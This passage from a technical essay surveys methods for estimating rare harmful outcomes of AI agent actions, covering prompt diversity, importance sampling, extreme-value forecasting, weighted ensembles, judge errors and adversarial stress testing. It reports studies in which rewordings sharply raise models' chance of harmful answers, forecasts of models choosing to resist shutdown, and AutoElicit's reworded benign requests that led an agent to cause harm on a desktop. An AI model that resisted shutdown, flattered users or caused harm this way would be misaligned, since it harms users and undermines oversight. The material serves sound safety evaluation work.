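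Zhang and colleagues' donation experiment, the nearest thing in their study to a rollout, gives another reason for doubt. One model tried to persuade another to give money to Save the Children. At each turn, the model being persuaded wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and a program chose one. The researchers measured how far the donations differed from those of real people by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Averaged over nine models, the gap was 0.390 with ordinary replies, 0.246 when the program chose according to the stated probabilities, and 0.198 when it ignored them and chose at random. The last two versions also differed in how many replies the model wrote, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that using the probabilities helped.

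The Pew result is more encouraging, since the stated percentages there tracked the real world better than simulated respondents did. However, an error of 0.22 means that 22% of the probability was on the wrong answers. An error of that size is tolerable for a question on which opinion splits 60 to 40, but far too large to distinguish a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

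### The stock disaster

Telling a model to avoid the obvious answer may produce the next most obvious one. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick the number 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found the same pattern across the industry. He gave 105 models 96 short prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and ran most prompts eight times per model. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and its share was the same when he dropped the one-word limit. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

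In an earlier version of the census, with 44 models, he also used the prompt "Name an unusual fruit". The word "unusual" raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but durian made up 44% of the answers, rambutan 34%, and the top three together 84%.

A request for unlikely disasters could also produce the same few answers repeatedly. For the backup deletion, common answers might include a ransomware attack an hour later and a faulty script that wipes the whole server. Both are unlikely and severe, so both satisfy the prompt. But if three such stories made up 84% of the answers, all other harms would share the remaining 16%, including mundane ones such as the nightly backup job having failed for months without anyone checking.

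The fruit example is only an analogy, since a prompt about a particular server contains facts, such as the failing nightly job, that can steer the model away from stock answers. Still, the census suggests the word "unlikely" will add less variety than those facts do.

### Varying the premises

Different premises put different facts in front of the simulator. For the backup deletion, a developer could start some rollouts from each of these:

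- The database disk fails the morning after the deletion.
- An auditor requests records from last year.
- A second agent is restoring a file from an old archive while the first one deletes it.
- The administrator who set up the backups has left the company.

Suppose the simulator generates the data loss in 1 of every 20,000 plain rollouts, as in the earlier example. A hundred plain rollouts then have a 0.5% chance of including it. If a higher temperature made the loss ten times as common, the chance would still be only about 5%. Suppose the developer instead divides the hundred rollouts evenly among twenty premises, one of which is the disk failure. Recovering from a disk failure requires a backup, so describing the recovery may lead the simulator to the failed nightly job. If a rollout from this premise has a one in four chance of ending in the data loss, there is a 76% chance that at least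 one of the five will.

The quarter applies only when the disk fails at the wrong moment, because the prompt assumed that failure. If the failure follows one deletion in 250, the loss follows one deletion in 1,000 (0.25 × 1/250). A developer who skips this multiplication will overstate the probability of loss 250-fold.

Jang and colleagues compared raising the temperature with varying the wording of the question and the order of the options while keeping the facts the same. On 13 of the survey questions, varied wording cut the error from 0.481 to 0.374. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut it by only 0.016, about 15% as much. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. On open questions, such as which problem facing the country matters most, rewording increased the effective number of different answers by a factor of about 2.7, averaged over four models.

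A change of premise is most likely to help when it removes something the happy ending depends on. Adding detail about the people may not help. Matching the simulated people to the real respondents' age, income, politics and other traits did not reduce the survey error (0.484, against 0.459 with generic people). Replacing "an administrator" with "a tired administrator" may do just as little.

Failure enumeration is a good source of such premises, since every entry in a grid can start a rollout. If a single model invents premises freely, they will probably be stock ones, and the rollouts will be variations on familiar disasters. Records from the actual server and reports of past incidents are better sources than free invention.

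### Using several models

Switching models adds less variety than you would expect from the number of companies making them. Parikh took the most frequent answer from each of 105 models in each category and compared these with the first answers American students had given in an older study. Across 14 categories, the models' answers were as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. The tasks differed slightly, since the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is wide.

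Which models are used matters more than how many. The mainstream assistants from the large developers gave the most conventional answers, and models from the same family gave the same rare answers more often than chance would explain. Models with light post-training differed most from the rest, but some of their unusual answers were wrong. Phi-4, the most unusual model, gave many answers that no other model gave. In a sample of 22 of these, only 15 were valid, and the other seven would be false alarms in a harm forecast.

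Reasoning also narrowed the answers. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave less conventional answers without it. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning greatly helped the models they tested recognise harmful tasks, so it may work best to generate rollouts without reasoning and judge them with it.

A developer with access to a base model could use it as the simulator and an assistant as the judge. In the OLMo 3.1 family, the base model gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time, compared with 54% after supervised fine-tuning. But base models follow instructions poorly, and their most common answers are much the same as those of fine-tuned models. Among the most common answers in each category, the base models that Parikh examined already ranked the census's top answer first in 56–68% of categories.

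## Estimating rare outcomes by weighted sampling and extrapolation

A prompt that assumes a disk failure makes data loss more common in the rollouts, but their loss rate no longer shows how often the simulator would produce the loss without that assumption. Importance sampling estimates this original frequency. It draws rollouts from an altered distribution in which the harm is common, then weights each rollout to correct for the alteration.

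### How the weights work

Let p(x) be the probability that the simulator produces the rollout x, and let h(x) be 1 if x contains the harm and 0 if it doesn't. The generation probability P is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible rollouts. If q is the proposal distribution, multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The last expression is an average over rollouts drawn from q, in which each harmful rollout counts as its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), and each harmless one counts as zero. So a developer can estimate P by drawing n rollouts from q, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is P, as long as q can produce every harmful rollout that p can.

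Suppose the simulator generates the backup loss in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, and a proposal raises this to 1 in 5. In the ideal case, the proposal makes every harmful rollout exactly 2,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 rollouts drawn from the proposal will contain the loss, and the estimate will be about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the simulator's rate.

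The number of harmful draws has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 9, so the relative error is about 9%. Plain sampling has a relative error of √((1 − P)/(nP)) and needs about 1.25 million rollouts to reach 9%, which is 2,500 times as many as sampling from the proposal.

### When the variance explodes

That saving depends on the weights being equal. The variance of a single draw is

Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − P²,

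and one term can dominate the sum if q makes some harmful rollout much less likely than p does.

Suppose the company can lose its records in two ways. A failed disk accounts for 0.00008 of the 0.0001 probability, and a software fault that has been corrupting the newer copies accounts for the other 0.00002. The developer builds a proposal around disk failure, and it generates that failure in 20% of draws but the software fault in only one draw per million.

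A set of 500 draws will almost certainly contain no software fault, so the estimate will be about 0.00008 and will look precise. The fault will appear in about one in 2,000 such sets, with a weight of 0.00002/0.000001 = 20. That one rollout adds 20/500 = 0.04 to the estimate, which is 400 times the true probability. The estimate is still unbiased, because these rare overestimates offset the slight underestimates in the other sets. But its relative error is now about 900% instead of 9%, and a typical set of draws shows no sign of the problem.

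Importance sampling is better at measuring a harm that someone has already described than at discovering a new one, because the developer needs some idea of which routes lead to the loss in order to sample them more often. A developer who could already list every route would have little need for the rollouts.

The best proposal draws only harmful rollouts, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight then equals P, and a single draw gives the exact answer, but building this proposal requires knowing P. Real proposals also produce many harmful rollouts that the original simulator would rarely produce. These have almost no weight, so a hundred harmful draws may be only as informative as a few equally weighted ones, and the number of samples needed falls by a factor far smaller than 2,500.

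### Four estimators on small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from ordinary samples. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each input consisted of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish text.

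The reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The targets were tokens whose probability by this measure fell between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these targets even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and differ in how they build the proposal:

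- *Independent Token Gradient* raises the probability of input tokens that, on average, push the model toward the target. It treats each position in the input separately.
- *Metropolis–Hastings* takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that score high for the target. This lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

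The other two use activation extrapolation, which means fitting a distribution to the numbers inside the model and reading the rare event off its tail:

- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give over 4 billion artificial ones.
- *Gaussian Logit Difference* fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

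Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss depends only on this ratio, so a tenfold error counts the same at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, with a tenfold underestimate scoring 6.70 and a tenfold overestimate 1.40.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
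|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess is used in place of plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. The random walk did best on the largest model, and Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the best methods were inaccurate, scoring about the same as an estimator that was always ten times too high.

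They think extrapolation could still be useful, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a seemingly random number. Finding an input that produces a particular number is practically impossible, but we can estimate that number's probability by treating the output as random. Similarly, a simulator might have some chance of generating a harm that no search can find.

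### A retest without the answers

The scores above depend on a correction that wouldn't be available in practice, because it requires knowing true probabilities. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same models without this correction, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For the rarest targets, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

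They also tested their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could be split into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the step before. Their sampler works on the model's internal states, repeatedly keeping those closest to producing the target and exploring around them. The method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. When estimates that were too high or too low were penalized roughly equally, it scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could score better simply because it tended to overestimate.

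So the best estimator depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Someone deciding whether to allow an irreversible deletion might prefer the method that errs high, but someone screening thousands of routine actions would get too many false alarms from it. In either case, an importance-sampling estimate of zero means only that the sampling failed to find the event, as when a set of ordinary rollouts contains no examples of it.

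### Harmful answers that take thousands of samples

Wu and Hilton varied the input and had the model answer deterministically, whereas rollouts keep the plan fixed and vary the continuation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also used a fixed input in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to the same request.

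The first experiment used plain sampling on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with nothing added to get around the models' safety training. Each of five models answered every request once by always choosing the most likely token, then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
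|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models can look equally safe when judged on one answer but differ in safety over thousands of answers, as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B do here. Similarly, typical forecasts for two plans could both show nothing going wrong, even though one plan is far more likely to end badly.

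For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They had two ways to keep the proposal distribution, q, close to the original model's distribution, p. One was to blend the two models' probabilities at each token, so that q can still produce any answer the original can. The other was to use the altered model for only the first part of an answer and let the original finish it. After the switch, p and q give every token the same probability, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight.

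A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven. The researchers chose the strength, blend and switching point on a tenth of the requests to minimize variance, then used the same settings for all the requests.

The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The worked example above uses the same probability and sample size, but its ideal proposal reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 2,500, compared with about 20 here.

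The agreement is also hard to check for answers that rare. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 plain samples will contain one on average, but 37% of the time they will contain none. The published comparison leaves out requests for which plain sampling found nothing. It is therefore good evidence for probabilities around 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but much weaker evidence for rarer ones.

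Angell and colleagues also applied the method to harmless but leading questions, using 20 to test for sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and 20 to test for making up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped most when the fault was rare.

### Small changes in wording

Because these estimates took less computation, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request affects the probability of harm. They had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make harmful responses more likely. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording.

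The smallest of these estimates may be too low, because the proposal may have missed the most likely route to a harmful answer. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the increase. But plain sampling confirmed that the effect is large. On a subset of 100 requests, each tried 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

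If simulators are this sensitive, the estimated risk of the backup deletion may depend on whether the prompt says that the agent "deletes old backups" or "clears archives older than ninety days". A precise estimate for one description would then be weak evidence of the plan's risk. A developer could average the estimates over several descriptions, and a wide spread in the estimates would be a sign that none is reliable.

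### Extrapolating from the largest values

Importance sampling estimates the risk of one request or plan. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict what will happen over many more requests than a developer can test. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, and use the largest probabilities in a small test to predict the largest in a much bigger deployment.

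Their argument uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the individual values come from. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, after converting each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. The score that only 1 query in n exceeds therefore satisfies

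−ln n = aψ + b, or ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to ψ. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

p can rise sharply as the number of plans grows. Suppose the top 1 in 100 deletion plans has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of losing the records in a rollout, and the top 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and on a straight line it halves again with each further factor of ten. The top 1 in 10,000 would then have at least a 1 in 100 chance, and the top 1 in 100,000 at least a 1 in 10 chance. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 plans that showed almost no risk could therefore predict a serious risk among 100,000 plans.

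Jones and colleagues argue but do not prove that elicitation probabilities follow this pattern. They draw an analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and then check the fit.

### Three forecasts and their errors

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
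- The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each of n queries once. It can be high even if every query is fairly safe. Ten thousand queries with a 1 in 10,000 chance each have an aggregate risk of 63%.

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each substance. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which they could read directly from the model's token probabilities. They compared their method with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine the predicted tail.

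The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so 1 means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 10.

| Quantity | Error with the Gumbel tail | Error with the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method did better on all three, but an error of 1.7 still means an estimate is off by a factor of 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the log-normal fit underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. More test queries improved the Gumbel method, presumably because a larger test captures more of the tail, but hardly changed the log-normal fit.

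A smaller experiment measured elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and checking each for a keyword. The average error in the worst-query risk was only 0.17 powers of ten. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would pass 50%. However, this test used only substances for which the highest probability in 100 queries was below 50%, and many of those probabilities were large enough to show up in 100 samples. Forecasts would be most useful for rare outputs, but the evidence for those comes mainly from fixed sentences.

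The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as whether an assistant should resist being shut down. The researchers varied the instructions that set up the assistant and forecast the highest probability of the bad answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not match its behavior as an agent.

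These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They also depend on ten values, so a few unusual queries can change the slope of the line. The longest extrapolation in the study covered a factor of about a thousand.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. They simply assumed that the second group resembled the first, without using a straight line. This method worked well, but it can't predict a value higher than any in the test.

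For consequence forecasts, plans would replace queries. A developer could estimate the chance of data loss for each of 1,000 deletion plans, then use those estimates to predict the highest chance among 100,000. The developer would learn that some plan will probably be dangerous, but not which one. The prediction would also fail if an optimiser chose the plans, because they would come from a different distribution. As Wang and colleagues warned, the optimiser would tend to pick the plans whose risks the simulator underestimates.

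### The weights lead back to the simulator

All of these studies estimate how often a model produces a certain output. In a consequence forecast, importance weights therefore correct the simulator's errors about the world no better than plain rollouts do. If the simulator understates the probability of data loss tenfold, even a perfect importance-sampling estimate will be ten times too low, and its narrow error bars will make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

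The estimates can still help compare two deletion plans. If the simulator understates the risk of data loss by a similar factor for both, the ratio between their estimates will be about right. That is a big assumption, since the simulator may understate the risk more for the plan whose failure is less familiar.

In principle, the estimate would give the occurrence probability if each rollout were instead weighted by its real probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Nobody knows the real probability of a whole story about a server, but people often know the probability of one event in it. The factor of 1/250 in the earlier disk-failure example is a weight of this kind, and it can come from maintenance records instead of the simulator. The rest of the story still depends on the simulator, and the estimate covers only losses that begin with a failed disk.

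### Token probabilities and long rollouts

Calculating an ordinary importance weight requires the probability of the same text under both p and q. Angell and colleagues built their proposal distribution by altering the model, which required access to its parameters. A developer who uses a commercial model through an API usually can't do this and may not get token probabilities either.

A pre-mortem prompt could serve as a proposal without any change to the model. The developer would draw rollouts with the prompt that says the deletion ended badly, then calculate how likely the plain prompt was to produce the same text. The provider would only need to report token probabilities for text the developer supplies. However, a story written to explain a known disaster will probably foreshadow it from the first line, so the plain prompt would give nearly all such stories a negligible probability,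 making the weights extremely uneven.

If the simulator reasons before it writes, the weight has to include the reasoning, which some providers hide. The probabilities also have to match the sampling settings, including the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens.

Length is a bigger obstacle because a rollout's weight is the product of p/q over all its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose log(p/q) varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about a 5% difference in a typical token's probability. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. If the weights are roughly log-normal, 1,000 draws are then equivalent to about 780 equally weighted ones. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 5, and even a billion draws would be equivalent to less than one.

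In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model so that the event becomes more common. They hold the copy closer to the original when the importance weights start to look unstable. Training follows a separate signal of progress toward the event, so it can begin before anyone has seen an example. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training, on events with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. These events were the appearance of particular tokens, which a program can check.

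That is a much larger improvement over plain sampling than Angell and colleagues found, but the events were far rarer, which leaves more room for improvement. The models were also small (at most 2.6 billion parameters). The appearance of a token is much easier to define than "the company permanently loses its records", and a harm that nobody has thought of provides no signal to train on.

Another approach takes a random walk through complete texts, changing part of the text at each step, so it needs no separate proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops one such method. When Yang and colleagues tested it on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them. They think this is because small changes rarely lead from an ordinary text to an isolated group of unusual ones.

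Angell and colleagues give a formula for simulated conversations in which only the altered model's turns count toward the weight, because the same user simulator writes the other turns under both p and q. In the backup case, a developer could alter only the turn that decides whether the disk fails. Angell and colleagues have not tested the formula, and their experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason first.

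### Copying the rollouts that look dangerous

Weighted ensemble sampling can also find rare events more efficiently while drawing every token from the original simulator. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation partway through and give more of the sampling budget to unfinished texts that seem more likely to reach the event, judging by the model's internal representations. On safety-related tasks with small and large models, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

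In the backup example, suppose the disk fails in 1 of every 250 simulated rollouts and 1 in 40 of those rollouts ends in data loss, so the overall rate of data loss is 1 in 10,000. A developer starts 1,000 rollouts, and the disk fails in about four. The developer then runs 100 continuations of each, counting each continuation as a hundredth of a rollout. About ten of the 400 continuations end in data loss, so the estimate is 10 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.0001.

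The relative error is about 60%, mostly because the estimate depends on only four disk failures. Plain sampling would need about 29,000 complete rollouts to do as well. The developer needs no token probabilities, and the copies can be of any length, so this method looks easier to apply to consequence forecasts than ordinary importance sampling. The difficulty is choosing which rollouts to copy. A disk failure is an obvious warning sign, but a nightly job that reports "completed with warnings" might not be, and if such rollouts get too little of the budget, the developer will rarely see where they lead.

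### How judge errors distort the estimate

Every estimate so far counts what the judge flags, which may not be what the rollouts contain. If the judge recognises a share r of the harmful rollouts and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the method estimates

P · r + (1 − P) · f.

Suppose the true probability of harm, P, is 1 in 10,000, and that 80% of harmful rollouts (r) and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones (f) are flagged. Correct flags then contribute 0.00008 to the estimate and false flags about 0.001, so the estimate is nearly 11 times too high, and 93% of it comes from false flags. Missing a fifth of the real harms lowers the estimate by only 0.00002. To keep false flags to a tenth of the true probability, f would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 harmless rollouts with no false flags.

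Importance sampling leaves this error in place and makes it harder to see. In the ideal example, about 400 of the 500 draws are harmless. The proposal makes harmless rollouts slightly less common than the simulator does, so their average weight is 0.9999/0.8 ≈ 1.25, which is 2,500 times the weight of a harmful rollout. Each harmless rollout wrongly flagged as harmful therefore adds an average of 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true probability. With f at 1 in 1,000, about a third of all sets of 500 draws contain at least one such false flag, and the rest show no sign of the problem.

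Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error but do not measure how often it is wrong. Their results allow a rough check. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, 63% of requests that never produce a harmful answer would appear to produce one within 10,000 samples. That is close to the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If its false-flag rate was the same for every request, that rate was at most about 1 in 50,000, and most of the 74.0% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B must have produced a harmful answer. The judge could still have wrongly flagged one model's refusals more often than another's.

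The weights make it easier to find the mistakes that matter. In the example, the judge flags about 80 rollouts, nearly all with tiny weights, and a person can read them in order of weight, starting with the largest. A flagged rollout with a large weight is probably either a false flag or a route to the harm that the proposal undersampled, like the software fault with a weight of 20, and reading the rollout will usually show which.

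## Adversarial search for severe outcomes

Adversarial search uses optimisation to find conditions or event sequences that lead to a severe outcome. The result of each rollout determines what to try next. Unlike importance sampling, it has no weights that recover the simulator's original rate. If 40 of its last 50 rollouts end with the company losing its records, the search has found a way to cause the loss, but the loss may still be extremely unlikely.

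### Adaptive stress testing

The clearest version of the method comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, the search worked like this:

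1. A simulator places the aircraft in a realistic starting position. It has a probability for every disturbance, meaning anything that chance decides. Here the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres.
2. At each time step, a search program picks a disturbance and the simulator moves the aircraft.
3. When the encounter ends, the program receives a score.
4. The program tries again, returning more often to choices that scored well but also trying neglected ones.
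5. After 2,000 attempts, it returns the path with the highest score.

If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation, the score of a path is

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + R, if the path ends in failure, or

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) − d, if it does not.

R is a large constant, and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the path was from a failure. The program uses the miss distance to choose which harmless paths to develop. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest.

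The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain sampling found none. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system told them to climb at the same rate. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, so the search had found a real one. When it found no failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable or the search had missed one.

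*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used for aircraft, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

### Dropping the probability term

For the backup deletion, d could be the number of further things that would have to go wrong before the company lost its records. With R = 100 and natural logarithms, four stories would score as follows:

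| Story | Simulator's probability | Score | Score without the probability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing breaks (d = 2) | nearly 1 | −2 | −2 |
| The disk fails and the newer backups turn out to be incomplete | 1 in 1,000 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Criminals encrypt every system just after the deletion | 1 in a million | 86.2 | 100 |
| Two fires destroy the server room and the off-site copies on the same night | 1 in 10 billion | 77.0 | 100 |

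The term makes the search rank the disk failure first. Without it, the three disasters tie, and the program returns whichever it reaches first. That will often be far-fetched, because a story can go wrong in so many ways if probability doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues make the same point about driving, where an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment.

The constant R also has to be large enough. If it were 3 instead of 100, the disk failure would score −3.9, and the search would choose the story in which nothing breaks. Because every failure gets the same R, the search looks for the most likely failure rather than the worst. If a developer defines failure as "any lost file", the search will return a common, trivial loss, so the definition has to include severity.

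When a language model is the simulator, p should cover only the events the search chooses. If p were the probability of the full text, a story would score lower just for being long or mentioning the exact time of the disk failure.

Lee and colleagues also searched for paths on which one collision-avoidance system failed and another did not. Across 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only the older system failed. A developer could compare two plans this way, such as deleting the archives and moving them to cheaper storage. The search would then exclude failures that a simulator error causes in both plans, but not those it causes in only one.

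### Learning from agents that fail more often

When every early attempt ends well, a search for failures has little information to guide it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by using failures from earlier in an agent's training. One of their agents kept a simulated humanoid standing. Once the agent was trained, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but it had fallen far more often early in training. The researchers trained a predictor on those early falls and used it to pick the starting positions most likely to make the trained agent fail.

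The guided search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For an agent driving a simulated car, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to 5, about 198 times fewer. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling, so the same predictor can help estimate how often failures occur.

The method assumes that weak agents' failures are related to those of strong agents. If that holds for language models, researchers could use a small model's mistakes with backups to choose which deletion plans deserve a search that uses more compute. The method would not help find failures that only a capable agent can cause.

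### Simulators told to cause trouble

A language model can act as both the simulator and the search program when prompted to steer events toward harm while keeping them realistic. The instruction to keep events realistic replaces the log-probability term, so how well the search avoids far-fetched stories depends on how well the model judges what is realistic.

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced an early example, ToolEmu, the simulator that Tang and colleagues used. Unlike the standard emulator, ToolEmu's adversarial emulator receives the risks listed for each test case. It uses them to set up situations in which the agent is likely to fail, as *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes. It therefore looks for circumstances that lead to a listed harm and is not designed to find harms that nobody has listed.

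*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be valid real-world risks. This is ToolEmu's precision, although the paper calls the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of ToolEmu's 144 test cases.

The cases behind that 23.9% were designed to be high-stakes, so it is not an accident rate. *SafeSearch* (2025), a simulated test for agents that search the web, gives the same warning about its own failure rates. In *SafeAgent* (2025), for example, when an agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the adversarial simulator has to fill the file with something risky, such as confidential data. The test then shows what the agent does with confidential data, but not how often such a file contains any.

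### Searching on a real desktop

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a working computer desktop instead of simulated tools. Its method, AutoElicit, searches over the wording of the user's request. A model proposes a harm that could plausibly follow from an ordinary task, then rewords the task slightly to make the harm more likely. Three judge models score each wording, and the method discards those that no real user would write or that ask for the harm outright. An agent carries out the request, and an evaluator model decides from a summary of the run whether the agent did any harm. If it didn't, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

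On operating-system tasks, the search led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do harm for up to 72.5% of the starting requests, though the evaluator rated the harm high or critical for only about 10%. The original tasks had caused no harm in five runs each, but this is weak evidence of safety because it is compatible with a harm rate of up to 45%. Still, 69–86% of the successes needed at least one revision, so the search was responsible for much of the harm.

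Three researchers then reviewed a sample of the reported harms and confirmed 79.5% of them. This figure is precision, since the sample contained only reported harms, although the paper calls it a true positive rate. The researchers also agreed with the evaluator on 98% of 50 runs it had labeled harmless.

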